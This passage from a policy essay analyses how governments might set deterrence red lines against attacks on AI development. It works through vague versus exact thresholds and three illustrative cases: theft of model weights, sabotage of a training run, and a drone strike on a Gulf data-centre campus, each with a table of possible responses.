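A simple calculation shows how a vague threshold can deter smaller attacks. Suppose an attacker gains 1 for each week of delay, can cause at most eight weeks, and would lose 20 if punished. If the victim punishes only delays of four weeks or more, the attacker's best option is to stop just short of four weeks, for a gain of almost 4. If the threshold is vague, the attacker might guess that the chance of punishment rises evenly from zero for no delay to 100 percent for eight weeks. The expected penalty for a delay of *x* weeks is then

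20 × *x*/8 = 2.5*x*.

That exceeds the gain, *x*, for any delay, so the attacker does nothing.

But a vague line works badly if the attacker suspects a bluff. If the attacker thinks punishment is only a third as likely at every level, the expected penalty falls to about 0.83*x*, and the most profitable attack is the full eight weeks. Under an exact threshold, an attacker with the same doubts would still do better to stop just short of four weeks, because going to eight would gain 8 but carry an expected penalty of about 6.7. In this example, a vague line deters more if the attacker takes it seriously, but an exact line limits the damage better if the attacker has doubts.

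A vague line is also harder to obey. A rival that doesn't know what is forbidden may restrain the wrong units. Officials in the government that drew the line may disagree about whether it covers an incident, and have to settle the question during a crisis.

The NATO allies have combined the two approaches. Since 2014 they have said that a cyberattack could trigger their promise of collective defence, but that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that several significant attacks might together amount to an armed attack. A red line for AI could likewise add up the damage from attacks over a year. If the limit were four weeks in total, the second three-week attack would cross it. But the victim would need to trace both attacks to the same state, which is harder if the attacker changes its methods.

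A red line that specifies the prohibited act but leaves the penalty vague is probably the easiest kind to defend. The rival knows what to avoid, and the victim can still choose a response that suits its evidence and its allies.

### First case: weights copied from an American laboratory

Suppose a developer in California discovers that an intruder has spent the past two weeks copying the weights of its best model. American agencies are fairly confident that a Chinese intelligence service was responsible, and a file transfer suggests that the copy is on servers near Shanghai.

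Stealing model weights is a clearly defined act, but it may be unclear how much a thief must copy to cross the red line. A thief with only 60 percent of the file has much less than 60 percent of a working model. But if only a complete copy crosses the line, a thief can take most of the weights and come back for the rest. It would be safer to prohibit any deliberate copying and adjust the penalty to the amount copied.

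Washington's obvious demand is that China delete the stolen copy of the model, but nobody could verify this, because a thief can delete the file in front of inspectors and keep another on a drive. A ban on running the model for customers, giving it to companies or publishing it would be easier to verify, since outsiders have some chance of noticing those activities.

| Reply | What it could achieve | Cost of acting |
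|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Lets Beijing limit the use of the copy without embarrassment | Shows Beijing some of what investigators know |
| Public accusation and charges | Alerts allies and other developers | Embarrasses the developer; the hackers probably never stand trial |
| Sanctions on companies that use the copy | Makes the weights less valuable commercially | Retaliation, and perhaps the end of talks on AI |
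| Hacking the servers to delete it | Removes the copies that the hackers find | Doubtful legality, and other copies may survive |
| Military strike on the servers | Stops use at that site | Unlawful, and could start a war between nuclear powers |

The sanctions would do damage beyond lost trade. After Bessent's threat in July, Triolo warned that retaliation could prevent both the planned AI dialogue and the September summit, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. Reuters also reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Such limits could hurt American companies, which were using Chinese models for about 60 percent of the text they processed through OpenRouter, a popular service for accessing many models.

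If Washington does nothing, China keeps the model and may reasonably expect the next theft to go unpunished. Other states would draw the same conclusion if they found out. The private warning is the least demanding option and could come within days, while the weights are still valuable. Its main weakness is that China may ignore it, so Washington would need to have sanctions ready.

### Second case: a training run silently corrupted

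Now suppose that an American developer loses five weeks of training, and engineers find altered code on the machines that check for faulty chips. Under a threshold of four weeks, the harm is great enough to cross the line. The difficulty is proof, because the accusation depends on three separate judgments. If investigators are 80 percent sure that someone altered the code deliberately, 75 percent sure that a particular group did it if so, and 90 percent sure that the group was then working for a foreign government, their confidence in the whole accusation is

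0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 54 percent.

Each judgment sounds fairly solid, but the government would be wrong almost half the time. A line that asks for "high confidence" should therefore say that this applies to the whole accusation. One way to handle such uncertainty is to reserve harsher replies for better evidence:

| Confidence | Reply | Cost if the accusation is wrong | Cost of holding back if it is right |
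|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Restore a clean copy and ask about an accident through the incident channel | The rival learns that the run failed | The saboteur learns that the method works |
| 50 to 80% | Private warning | An innocent rival takes offence and may hide its own work better | Another run may fail |
| 80 to 95% | Sanctions, or lawful non-military countermeasures | Innocent companies suffer, and countermeasures could themselves break the law | Other states see sabotage go unpunished |
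| Above 95%, with grave physical damage and more attacks likely | Limited force in self-defence | A war over a mistake | Further destruction and possibly deaths |

These percentages are illustrative, and a government wouldn't want to publish them, since an attacker could then try to leave just enough doubt to stay below them. A government would still benefit from agreeing on them privately before anger or political pressure affects the decision.

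At 54 percent confidence, the table's recommended response is a private warning. The five lost weeks alone would not justify force at any level of confidence, because the equipment still works and nobody has been hurt. If the developer can restore the run and keep the saboteur out, waiting for better evidence does relatively little harm. Waiting would be much harder if the government believed the rival was using those five weeks to gain a decisive lead.

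### Third case: drones hit a campus abroad

The last case is a 200-megawatt AI campus in a Gulf state. A local company owns the building, an American company owns the chips, and an American developer uses them to train its next model. Eight drones attack at night, killing two technicians. Two drones hit the cooling plant and one lands on a substation outside the fence, which stops all work for three months.

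A red line that covers only hits on the data centre would exclude the strike on the substation, even though that strike may have caused most of the delay. In the 2026 attacks on Amazon, a drone that landed near the Bahrain site still damaged it. The line should therefore apply to the loss of service, wherever the strike lands. Washington would also have to decide in advance whether owning the chips is enough to bring the campus under its protection.

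Drones leave wreckage that investigators can trace to a manufacturer, but a state can supply them to a militia and deny ordering the attack. A larger attack raised this problem in September 2019, when drones and missiles struck Saudi oil plants and briefly cut the country's output by about half. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, while Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran. In response, President Trump tightened sanctions, sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia, and reportedly approved a secret cyberattack, but did not bomb Iran.

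| Reply | Cost of acting | Cost of stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning to the suspected sponsor | Very little | Investors and the host may see it as weakness |
| Air defences and help with repairs | Expensive interceptors, and troops within range of attack | The attacker pays nothing for what it has done |
| Sanctions on the sponsor and its drone makers | Slight if the sponsor is already under heavy sanctions | For the same reason, the sponsor may hardly notice them |
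| Cyberattack on the unit that launched the drones | Reveals a capability, and may spread or fail | The public may not see any reply |
| Strikes on launch sites, at the host's request | Retaliation against the host, and possibly a regional war | The sponsor may rebuild and attack again |

Force has a better legal basis here than in the other two cases because this was a physical attack that killed people, though the usual limits on self-defence would still apply. The host is also the attacker's neighbour, so it might reject American strikes that would provoke more drone attacks and ask for interceptors instead. Before announcing any red line, Washington should therefore agree with the host on what each would do after an attack.
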